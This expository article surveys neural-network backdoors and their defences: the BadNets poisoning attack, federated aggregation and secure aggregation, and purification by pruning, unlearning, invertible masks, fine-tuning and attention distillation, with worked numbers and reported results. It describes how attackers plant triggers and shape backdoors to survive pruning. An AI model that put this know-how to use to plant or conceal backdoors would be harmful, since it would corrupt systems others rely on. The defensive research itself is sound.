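# Removing backdoors from trained neural networks, compared with defences applied during federated training

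## What a backdoor is and where it can be stopped

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally. Defenders can act at two points. After training, the model's owner can change its weights to remove the backdoor while preserving ordinary performance, which is called purification. Defenders can also act during federated learning, in which many participants (clients) keep their data and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. The server, which has very different information from the owner of a finished model, can filter, weight or limit each client's contribution. A rule for doing so is called an aggregation defence.

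### The poisoned classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the case that most later work starts from. A user without the computing power to train a network sends its architecture to an outside trainer and gets weights back. She does not fully trust the trainer, so she accepts the weights only if the network reaches a target accuracy on held-out images. A malicious trainer adds images with a small patch and a wrong label to the training set. The network learns the ordinary task from the rest of the data, and learns from these images to give the wrong label when the patch is present.

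The first test used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong one. The error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and at most 0.09% of triggered images were not given the attacker's chosen label. The user's accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor, because none of her held-back images carries the trigger.

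A second network classified American traffic signs. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the network misclassified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a clean network. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. When the trigger was a small picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, though the average over all signs fell only to 87.1%. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed that drop, but only with a clean model for comparison, which someone who outsources training seldom has.

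Gu and colleagues then retrained the last layers of the American network on Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The backdoor weakened but survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. (In a Swedish network built from the clean American one, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%, so it does little harm by itself.) The retraining left the earlier, convolutional layers unchanged and wasn't meant as a defence, so it is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning removes backdoors. A more important finding was that three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture. If a backdoor has its own neurons, a defender may be able to remove them.

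### Measuring an attack and a defence

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy describe the state of a model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR as the number of times the backdoor activates divided by the number of triggered inputs. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

Take an invented test set of 1,000 clean images, 100 from each of ten classes, and an attacker who wants every triggered image to land in one of those classes. The tester stamps the trigger on the 900 images from the other nine classes. She leaves out the target class, since a correct answer there would look like a success for the attacker. Suppose that she tests the backdoored model and then three defences:

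| Model | Clean images labelled correctly | Clean accuracy | Triggered images given the attacker's label | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 940 of 1,000 | 94.0% | 873 of 900 | 97.0% |
| After a defence that works | 921 of 1,000 | 92.1% | 36 of 900 | 4.0% |
| After a defence that ruins the model | 100 of 1,000 | 10.0% | 0 of 900 | 0.0% |
| After a defence that does almost nothing | 938 of 1,000 | 93.8% | 846 of 900 | 94.0% |

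Defences need to be judged on both ASR and clean accuracy. A network that gives every image the same harmless label has an ASR of zero, and leaving the backdoor in place gives the best clean accuracy. Neither measures how often triggered images get the right label. In the second row, 864 triggered images did not get the attacker's label, but they may still have got a wrong one, so a tester who cares about that has to count correct answers on triggered images separately.

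When Abad and colleagues ran existing backdoor defences on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, several ruined the model, leaving its clean accuracy near zero. They also surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. The published results included an attack success rate (ASR) for roughly 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but included clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since clean accuracy hardly applies to a method that only detects backdoors and does not change the weights. Even so, the missing figures make many published results hard to compare.

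### One round of federated learning

Federated learning began as a way to train on data that people would rather not upload. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had phones in mind, with their photographs and typed messages. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

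1. The server picks some of the clients that are available.
2. These clients download the current model.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data for a while.
4. The server collects the clients' updates and combines them.
5. The server applies the result to the shared model, and the next round starts.

The standard rule for combining is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. If $w_t$ stands for the weights at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of clients in that round, and $w_{t+1}^k$ for the weights that client $k$ has after its local training, then

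$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k ,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the clients in the round. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after local training one particular weight stands at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20 respectively. The new shared value is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.29. Writing $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ for the update of client $k$ gives the same rule in the form that most work on defences uses:

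$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k .$$

Some experiments, including those in *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), use a plain average that gives every client the same weight.

This rule does not check where an update came from. The server receives updates but no data, so an attacker who controls a client can alter its training data, as in the traffic-sign case, or ignore the prescribed training and alter the update itself. Avent and colleagues treat altering the update as the greater power, because a defence that holds against it would also hold against poisoned data.

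How often an attacker can influence training depends on the kind of federation. In the setting Avent and colleagues call cross-device, the clients are phones or other small devices. There may be a million to ten billion of them, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each of 500 to 10,000 rounds. A malicious phone may take part in only one round or in none. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, and most take part in every round, so one malicious member can influence training continuously.

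### Why honest updates differ

Data is independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data is usually non-IID because the distribution differs from client to client. For example, one person may photograph dogs and another receipts. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways client data can differ: in the inputs, the mix of labels, which label belongs to a given input, and the amount of data.

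McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting handwritten digits by label, cutting them into 200 pieces and giving each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. With one choice of training settings, FedAvg took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when the digits were shuffled evenly among clients, and 229 rounds when they were sorted. Later experiments usually produce milder skew by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter α controls the skew, from very uneven mixes when α is small to nearly uniform ones when it is large.

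When clients hold very different data, training slows and, worse for a defender, attacks become harder to detect. Many aggregation defences look for updates that lie far from the rest, assuming that honest updates lie close together. But a client that has only seen threes and eights sends an honest update that looks very odd. Dang and colleagues point out that under severe heterogeneity, honest updates may already look like outliers, which makes malicious ones harder to pick out. A rule strict enough to block more of the attack then also discards rare but legitimate data.

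### What secure aggregation hides

Updates can reveal private data. In a model that predicts the next word, some weights change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can tell which words the user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) proposes a remedy that works because FedAvg needs only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel when the server sums the updates.

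For example, three clients hold the values 5, 9 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The first and second clients agree on the number 40, the first and third on 17, and the second and third on 25. In each pair, the earlier client adds the shared number to its value and the later one subtracts it. The first sends 5 + 40 + 17 = 62. The second sends 9 − 40 + 25 = −6, which is 94 modulo 100, and the third sends 2 − 17 − 25 = −40, which is 60. The server adds the three messages and gets 216, which is 16 modulo 100, the true sum of the values. Each message on its own looks like a random number. The full protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out halfway.

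Secure aggregation makes it hard to filter updates, because each individual update stays "uninspectable at all time" (*Meta Federated Learning*, 2021). *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes this tension between privacy and robust filtering, and points to attempts at a compromise, such as computing similarities between encrypted updates or testing clients in groups. The problem is unlikely to go away by itself, since *DisAgg* (2026) counts the protection of individual contributions as a central design requirement for practical federated systems. Purification avoids this problem because secure aggregation reveals the sum of the updates, and the resulting shared model can be inspected.

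### What each defender has to work with

| | Owner of a finished model | Federated server that can read each update | Federated server under secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | The final weights, and the model's answer to any input | Each client's update in every round, and the shared model after it | The sum of the updates in every round, and the shared model after it |
| Holds | Perhaps a little clean reference data | No client data; perhaps a little clean reference data | No client data; perhaps a little clean reference data |
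| Controls | The weights from now on, and whether to use the model at all | The choice of clients, the weight of each update, the shared model | The choice of clients, what happens to the sum, the shared model |
| Lacks | The trigger, the training history, often the training data | The trigger, and knowledge of which clients are honest | The trigger, knowledge of which clients are honest, and any view of a single update |
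| Can act | After the attacker has finished | In every round | In every round, but only on the total |

The middle column overstates what some servers can do. In cross-device training, the server cannot look up clients by name and normally gets a new sample of them each round, so it cannot build up a record of which ones behaved well.

The "perhaps" in the second row matters because a defender may not have clean reference data, the small trusted dataset used to purify or check a model. Abad and colleagues say the literature commonly assumes access to such a set, but they consider it unrealistic to expect someone who downloads a model to have clean samples from its original training data. It is more reasonable to expect fresh samples of the same kind. The assumption is even odder for a federated server, because federated training is designed to keep data away from it. Fenaux and colleagues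 suggest using public data, volunteers, or a trusted client who acts as the server, and they limit the set to about 1–4% of the total training data. With much more than that, they note, the server could train a model by itself.

The columns also describe different times as much as different people. Once training ends, the organisation that ran the server owns a finished model and can purify it like any other owner.

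### The attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to survive it. Defences that look excellent against a fixed attack can fail against an adaptive one, so testing only against fixed attacks gives at best an upper limit on how well a defence works. Only about 58% of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues were tested against an adaptive attacker (roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences).

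An attacker who hands over a finished model has to plant the backdoor before the new owner chooses a purification method, and can only guess which one it will be. A malicious client who takes part repeatedly in federated training can watch how the shared model changes from round to round and adjust. Fenaux and colleagues consider an extreme case, an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and its parameters and reads all the honest updates of a round before sending any of his own. Hardly any real attacker could do that, least of all under secure aggregation. They borrow their reasoning from cryptography, where a defence that withstands the strongest attacker should also withstand weaker ones. But a defence that fails against this attacker may still be good enough against a weaker one, such as a hacked phone.

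Most evidence for these defences comes from their inventors, and shows that a defence can work against the attacks they picked. Independent benchmarks run many methods through the same tests to see whether an advantage lasts when the dataset or the attack changes. Neither shows whether a low attack success rate (ASR) means that the backdoor is gone or only that the original trigger no longer activates it. Finding out requires looking inside the purified model or trying to bring the behaviour back. Simulated federations allow researchers to test backdoor removal and defences applied during training against the same attack, though usually on a small scale (Fenaux and colleagues use 20 clients). A proof covers every attack that meets its assumptions, but real attackers may not meet them. Nearly all of this work concerns image classifiers, so experiments on language models are needed to show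 how much of it carries over.

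## Pruning the neurons that carry the backdoor

If a backdoor has its own neurons, as in the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues, a defender can try to prune (delete) them. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed an early version of this defence, and later methods differ mainly in how they choose the neurons. The choice is difficult because the defender doesn't have the trigger and so can't observe which neurons respond to it.

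### Removing inactive neurons

In Fine-Pruning, the defender runs clean images through the network and records each neuron's mean activation, meaning its average output. She deletes neurons one at a time, least active first, and checks accuracy on clean images after each deletion. When accuracy has fallen too far, she stops and fine-tunes the network, which means training it a little longer on clean data. (In image networks, a "neuron" here usually means one filter of a convolutional layer, with all its outputs.)

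Two hypothetical backdoored networks each have a layer of six neurons. In the first, the backdoor has its own neuron, E. In the second, the backdoor uses neuron B, which the ordinary task also needs. This sharing is called neuron entanglement.

| Neuron | Mean activation on clean images, both networks | On triggered images, separate backdoor | On triggered images, entangled backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
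| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.00 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| F | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The defender sees only the clean activations, so she deletes neurons in the same order in both networks. Suppose she accepts losing up to 4 percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Neurons deleted | Clean accuracy, both networks | ASR, separate backdoor | ASR, entangled backdoor |
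|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| F | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| F, E | 94% | 3% | 97% |
| F, E, D | 88% | 3% | 97% |
| F, E, D, C | 71% | 3% | 96% |
| F, E, D, C, B | 45% | 3% | 2% |

Deleting D causes a 6-point drop, so she restores it and stops. The first network's backdoor is now nearly gone, but the second network's backdoor is intact. She could remove it only by continuing until she deleted B, which would ruin the network.

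Fine-tuning has the opposite strength to pruning. In one training step, a weight leading out of a neuron changes by the learning rate times an error signal times the neuron's activation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error signal of 0.5, a weight leading out of E changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001, and one leading out of B by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.035. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore has little effect on a separate backdoor neuron, but it can overwrite an entangled one.

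Liu and colleagues tested this on three networks, pruning only the last convolutional layer. The triggers were a pair of sunglasses for face recognition, a noise pattern for spoken digits and a Post-it note for traffic signs. The defender needed only the clean data she had held out for validation. Pruning alone, stopped after a 4% loss of accuracy, lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

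They then tried an attacker who expects pruning and concentrates the backdoor in neurons that clean images also activate. Against this attacker, pruning the face network did not lower the ASR until clean accuracy was already below 23%. In the speech network, getting the ASR down to 13% now cost 55% of accuracy instead of 4%. Adding fine-tuning helped a great deal, as these results for clean accuracy and ASR show:

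| Network and attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attacker | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attacker | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attacker | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Faces, attacker who expects pruning | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
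| Speech, attacker who expects pruning | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs, attacker who expects pruning | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

The traffic-sign attacker has an easier task, because any wrong label counts as a success. This attacker also prepared only for pruning, not for pruning followed by fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues gave no guarantee against an attacker who prepares for both, for example by finding weights that already perform well on clean data, so that fine-tuning would change them little.

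### Perturbing the weights

Mean activation is a crude guide, since many harmless neurons also activate weakly on clean images. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead searched for small changes to each neuron's weights and bias (the constant added to its input) that caused the most errors on clean images. With these changes, backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones, and most of their errors were misclassifications as the attacker's label, although no image contained the trigger. This is probably because a backdoor neuron is dormant on clean images, and scaling up its weights or bias can activate it.

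Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this to learn a mask $m$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each of the network's $n$ neurons:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, or error, on the clean reference data, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by its mask value. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ of relative size at most $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation finds a mask with which the network still classifies clean images well and withstands those changes. The constant $\alpha$ balances these two aims. The method then deletes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 and does no fine-tuning afterwards. ResNet-18, a common image network, has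 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a small amount of clean data is enough to learn the mask.

Wu and Wang tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 500 clean images, ANP lowered the average ASR from 97.6% to 1.2% and the average clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.5%. Fine-tuning at their higher learning rate lowered the ASR almost as far, to 3.0%, but reduced accuracy to 87.0%. With only 50 clean images, ANP still lowered the average ASR to 2.1%, but accuracy fell to 87.5%. ANP with 50 images did worst against the Blended attack, whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture. The ASR for that attack averaged 5.7% and varied widely between runs.

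Searching for longer for damaging changes can make the defence worse. At the standard limit of $\epsilon = 0.4$, increasing the search from one step to ten raised the ASR of the Blended attack from 0.46% to 31.34%, because too many harmless neurons looked suspicious. Clean accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%, so a defender without the trigger would not have noticed the failure. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a known attack and then using them against the unknown one. In their tests, the same value of $\alpha$ worked for several attacks.

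### Making the model forget the ordinary task

Another way to expose backdoor neurons is to damage the network's ordinary ability and see what survives. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, do this in two steps. The first is unlearning, which is training in reverse. It changes the weights $\theta$ to increase the error on clean images, and stops when the network does about as well as random guessing:

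$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L(f(x;\theta),\, y)$$

The second step freezes these damaged weights, written $\hat\theta$, and learns a mask over whole filters that brings the accuracy back as far as possible on the same images:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L(f(x;\, m \odot \hat\theta),\, y)$$

Unlearning mostly damages neurons that the ordinary task uses and leaves the backdoor largely intact. If recovery could change every weight, it would undo the damage. But it can only turn down whole filters, by lowering their mask values, so it tends to turn down those that contain backdoor neurons. The defender then deletes the filters with the lowest mask values from the original, undamaged network.

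Li and colleagues tested their method against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images. It did better than ANP against nine of them, and against all five attacks they tried on a subset of ImageNet. In one network with the BadNets patch trigger, deleting 41 neurons reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.20%, with no significant loss of clean accuracy.

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), by Lin, Liu and colleagues, needs no recovery step to find the neurons. It measures how far each neuron's weights move during unlearning. For neuron $j$ in layer $l$, the neuron weight change is

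$$\mathrm{NWC}^{(l)j} = \big\lVert \theta_{\mathrm{ul}}^{(l)j} - \theta_{\mathrm{bd}}^{(l)j} \big\rVert_1 ,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the unlearned and the backdoored weights. If a neuron's three weights go from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, −0.6 and 0.1, its weight change is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8. The neurons that move most when the model unlearns clean images are also, on the whole, those that would move most if it unlearned triggered ones. The defender can therefore rank neurons by suspicion using clean data alone. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) applies a similar test to the final layer. In one example, two neurons had scores of 23.20 and 12.43, far above the threshold of 3.5, and so came under suspicion.

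The backdoor survives unlearning even though its neurons change the most. Unlearning trains the model to get clean images wrong, and strengthening the backdoor neurons achieves this quickly by giving every image the attacker's label. Li and colleagues found that their unlearned models tended to give all clean images the attacker's label, which also lets the defender identify that label.

The 2024 work tested eight attacks, most of which had an ASR above 94% before any defence. Deleting the right number of neurons can bring the ASR to zero, but deletion alone tends to lower clean accuracy by more than 10 points, so the defender also needs clean data to fine-tune the network afterwards.

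### Pruning without clean data

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, remove the need for clean data. They generate images of random noise, give them random labels and make the model unlearn them. In their experiments, the resulting weight changes still correlate with those from unlearning triggered images, though they do not prove this. They delete the neurons with the largest changes and then have to repair the damage, which can be severe. With the SSBA attack, whose faint trigger differs from image to image, deletion reduced the ASR to 0.02% but also reduced clean accuracy to 40.6%.

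Simply averaging the pruned weights with the original backdoored ones raised accuracy to 89.8%, but it also raised the ASR to 40.6%. Lin and colleagues therefore first rearrange the pruned network using optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another while minimising the total distance it travels. Here the quantity is the function of the surviving neurons, and distance is measured between the neurons' weights. More of this function goes to positions where the backdoored network had large weight changes, so that clean weights fill the suspicious positions. They then take a weighted average of the rearranged network and the backdoored one. For SSBA, the defence reduced the ASR from 97.9% to 9.5% and clean accuracy from 92.9% to 85.3%.

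Lin and colleagues tested seven attacks on up to three datasets, 16 cases in all, and reran older methods with 5% of the clean data. They counted a defence as successful if the ASR ended below 20% and clean accuracy fell by less than 10 points. The table gives average clean accuracy and ASR.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.3% / 97.2% | 56.3% / 99.2% | 66.4% / 95.3% | |
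| Fine-Pruning | 92.2% / 58.7% | 52.3% / 52.9% | 65.5% / 6.8% | 8 of 16 |
| ANP | 92.1% / 36.5% | 52.2% / 20.3% | 61.8% / 9.9% | 10 of 16 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 89.6% / 19.4% | 28.4% / 0% | 57.3% / 23.2% | 7 of 16 |
| Noise pruning and fusion, no data | 88.6% / 5.8% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 64.1% / 3.4% | 16 of 16 |

A method that needs no data would suit a federated server, which usually has none, whereas some federated defences have the clients vote on which neurons to prune. But these results come from the method's inventors, who chose the settings for their own method and used default settings for the others.

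### A mask and its inverse

The methods so far sort neurons into those to keep and those to delete. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, add a large group that both tasks share and that nobody should delete. For each layer they learn a mask $a$ and a selection vector $s$, both with values between 0 and 1, and build two opposite masks from them:

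$$a' = \sigma(k[a-0.5]) + s \circ \sigma(k[(1-a)-0.5])$$

$$\bar a' = \sigma(k[(1-a)-0.5]) + s \circ \sigma(k[a-0.5])$$

The function $\sigma$ turns large negative numbers into almost 0 and large positive ones into almost 1, $k$ is 20, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. A neuron with $s = 1$ has the value 1 in both masks, so both keep it. If $s = 0$ and $a = 0.1$, the mask is about 0 and its inverse about 1, so the mask deletes the neuron and the inverse keeps it. If $s = 0$ and $a = 0.9$, the mask keeps the neuron and the inverse deletes it. The aim is for the mask to delete only the neurons specific to the backdoor, and for the inverse to delete only those specific to the ordinary task.

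Training starts by finding a mask that keeps the network's answers on clean images correct and whose inverse makes them wrong. It then alternates between two steps. The first searches for a small change to each clean image that makes the full network give a different answer and the inverse-masked network give that same answer. Since the inverse-masked network has lost neurons that the ordinary task needs, such a change probably works through the backdoor and can stand in for the unknown trigger. The second step adjusts the mask so that the masked network classifies the changed images correctly.

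Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates, each with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. They measured the ASR, the share of clean accuracy lost, and the recovery shortfall, which is how far accuracy on triggered images remains below the original clean accuracy, as a share of that original accuracy. If clean accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the network has lost 10% of it. If the network then labels 63% of triggered images correctly, the recovery shortfall is 1 − 63/90 = 30%.

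The table gives the median accuracy lost, ASR and recovery shortfall, in that order, all in per cent. FT-SAM and SAU are fine-tuning methods. FT-SAM trains on clean images, and SAU also trains the model to resist artificial triggers.

| Method | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 3.2 / 29.5 / 66.5 | 6.2 / 6.0 / 56.1 | 0.4 / 12.4 / 36.7 |
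| ANP | 0.0 / 51.4 / 65.8 | 0.0 / 25.2 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 16.7 / 56.9 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.0 / 71.1 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 80.6 / 93.3 | 0.0 / 80.6 / 89.6 |
| Invertible masks | 17.3 / 5.6 / 38.9 | 9.8 / 4.7 / 28.5 | 6.5 / 4.2 / 21.2 |
| FT-SAM | 19.0 / 4.6 / 55.3 | 3.6 / 4.8 / 33.7 | 0.0 / 3.3 / 15.5 |
| SAU | 23.5 / 1.9 / 57.7 | 11.6 / 2.0 / 42.1 | 4.5 / 2.3 / 37.1 |

Invertible masks clearly lower the ASR further than the older pruning methods do, but they also reduce accuracy more. Dunnett and colleagues describe them as competitive with fine-tuning and better at restoring the right label when clean data is scarce. The figures for 2 images per class support this, although losing a sixth of clean accuracy is a serious drawback. With 10 images per class, the masks still restore more correct labels, but FT-SAM loses much less accuracy. With 100, FT-SAM is better on all three measures.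 Pruning is therefore preferable to fine-tuning mainly when defenders have very few clean images.

### Where pruning fails

The older methods did much worse in these later tests than in their inventors' own. After ANP, the Blended attack had an ASR of 0.46% in Wu and Wang's experiments but 84.9% in those of Lin and colleagues, even though ANP had more clean data there. The two results are not directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues poisoned twice as large a share of the training images and used a different version of ResNet-18. Still, a defender cannot control how much data the attacker poisons, and a method that depends on it this much is hard to rely on.

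Pruning often fails against faint triggers spread over the whole image. Lin and colleagues found that the Blended attack still had an ASR of 99.3% after Fine-Pruning and 79.7% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* reports an ASR of 87.5% after Fine-Pruning and 86.8% after fine-tuning alone, so deleting neurons did not help. Invertible masks also gave uneven results against Blended and SSBA. The reason may be that the network detects such patterns with the same filters it uses for ordinary textures. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for ANP's failures against attackers who control the training process and tie the backdoor closely to ordinary features.

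Results can also vary with the images and the type of network. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, invertible masks left the simple BadNets attack with a median ASR of 63.0% even with 100 clean images per class, compared with 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Dunnett and colleagues also tried their method on a vision transformer, a newer design without convolutional filters, pruning parts of its internal representation instead. With 100 images per class, the ASR was 4.9% for BadNets and 0.1% for a second attack, but 67.3% for a third, whose trigger changes from image to image.

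## Fine-tuning and distillation on clean data

Fine-tuning on clean reference data is the simplest way to remove a backdoor from a trained model, and unlike pruning, it can work when the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task. But the results vary a great deal. In tests by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor but left the traffic-sign one almost intact. Later work partly explains this variation, and each newer method changes one part of the training to make fine-tuning more reliable.

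### Why ordinary fine-tuning often fails

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network containing a Blended backdoor on 5% of the clean training images for 100 epochs. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. Most of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer kept almost the same weights. The gradients were very small, and they were no larger for the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor than for the others.

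The gradients should be small because the network already fits the clean data. With the usual loss, the error signal for the correct label is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to that label. In the earlier pruning example, an error signal of 0.5 moved a weight leading out of the shared neuron B by 0.035. If the network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.999, the error signal is 0.001 and the same weight moves by 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.70 = 0.00007. Nothing else in the loss penalises the backdoor, since no clean image contains the trigger.

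Fine-tuning works better when the network has to learn something new. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, adapted a backdoored encoder, which turns images into features for a later classifier, to a new dataset. The ASR was 99.8% when they trained only the classifier, but fell to 12.7% within one epoch when they trained the whole network. When they instead fine-tuned a network on the task it had already learned, using a clean copy of the entire training set, a Blended backdoor still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs. The attacks differed, so the comparison is only rough, but it fits the explanation. This may also help to explain why the backdoor of Gu and colleagues survived retraining on Swedish signs, which left the convolutional layers unchanged.

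A backdoor can also be harder to remove when fewer of the training images are poisoned. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the images, retraining just the last layer brought the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets, Blended and SSBA below 5%. When 5% or less of the images were poisoned, both this method and full fine-tuning generally failed. With 1% poisoned, BadNets still had an ASR of 99.8% after full fine-tuning.

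Min and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's features, the values that enter its last layer. At 10% poisoning, triggered images formed a separate cluster, so a new last layer could give them a different label. At 1%, they overlapped with clean images of the attacker's chosen class, so a last layer that labels those clean images correctly tends to give the triggered ones the same label.

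This does not explain why fine-tuning failed in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who had poisoned 10% of the images. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Sha and colleagues found that raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 removed backdoors gradually over 100 epochs, and that a rate of 0.1 removed them within one epoch but also reduced clean accuracy. Results also vary by attack. Zhu and colleagues measured an average ASR of 38.8% across ten attacks after plain fine-tuning, but the ASR was 1.3% for WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and 93.9% for LF, which uses hard-to-see low-frequency changes as its trigger.

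### Copying the attention of a fine-tuned network

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use plain fine-tuning as a first step. They fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network, called the teacher, and keep its weights fixed. They then train the original network, the student, to classify clean images correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps. An attention map shows how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. If $F_i^l$ is the output of channel $i$ (one filter) in layer $l$, the map adds up the squared outputs of all $C$ channels:

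$$A(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i^l|^2$$

The distillation loss compares the maps of the teacher $T$ and the student $S$ after scaling each to length 1:

$$L_{\mathrm{NAD}}(F_T^l, F_S^l) = \left\lVert \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\lVert A(F_T^l)\rVert_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\lVert A(F_S^l)\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

Suppose a map has just two positions, the object and a corner of the image. If the teacher's map is (4, 3) and the student's is (3, 4), scaling gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the loss is about 0.28. It reaches zero when the student divides its response between the two positions in the same proportions as the teacher. The full training loss adds these terms, over several layers, to the ordinary classification loss:

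$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ L_{\mathrm{CE}}(F_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l} L_{\mathrm{NAD}}\big(F_T^l(x), F_S^l(x)\big) \Big]$$

Adding up the channels was essential. When Li and colleagues matched the raw outputs of each channel instead, the attack success rate of BadNets stayed at 98.4%, compared with 3.8% when they matched attention maps. They argue that the sum passes a training signal to backdoor neurons even when clean images do not activate them. This explanation cannot hold for a neuron whose output is exactly zero, because the gradient of its square is also zero, so the method probably depends on backdoor neurons being at least weakly active on clean images.

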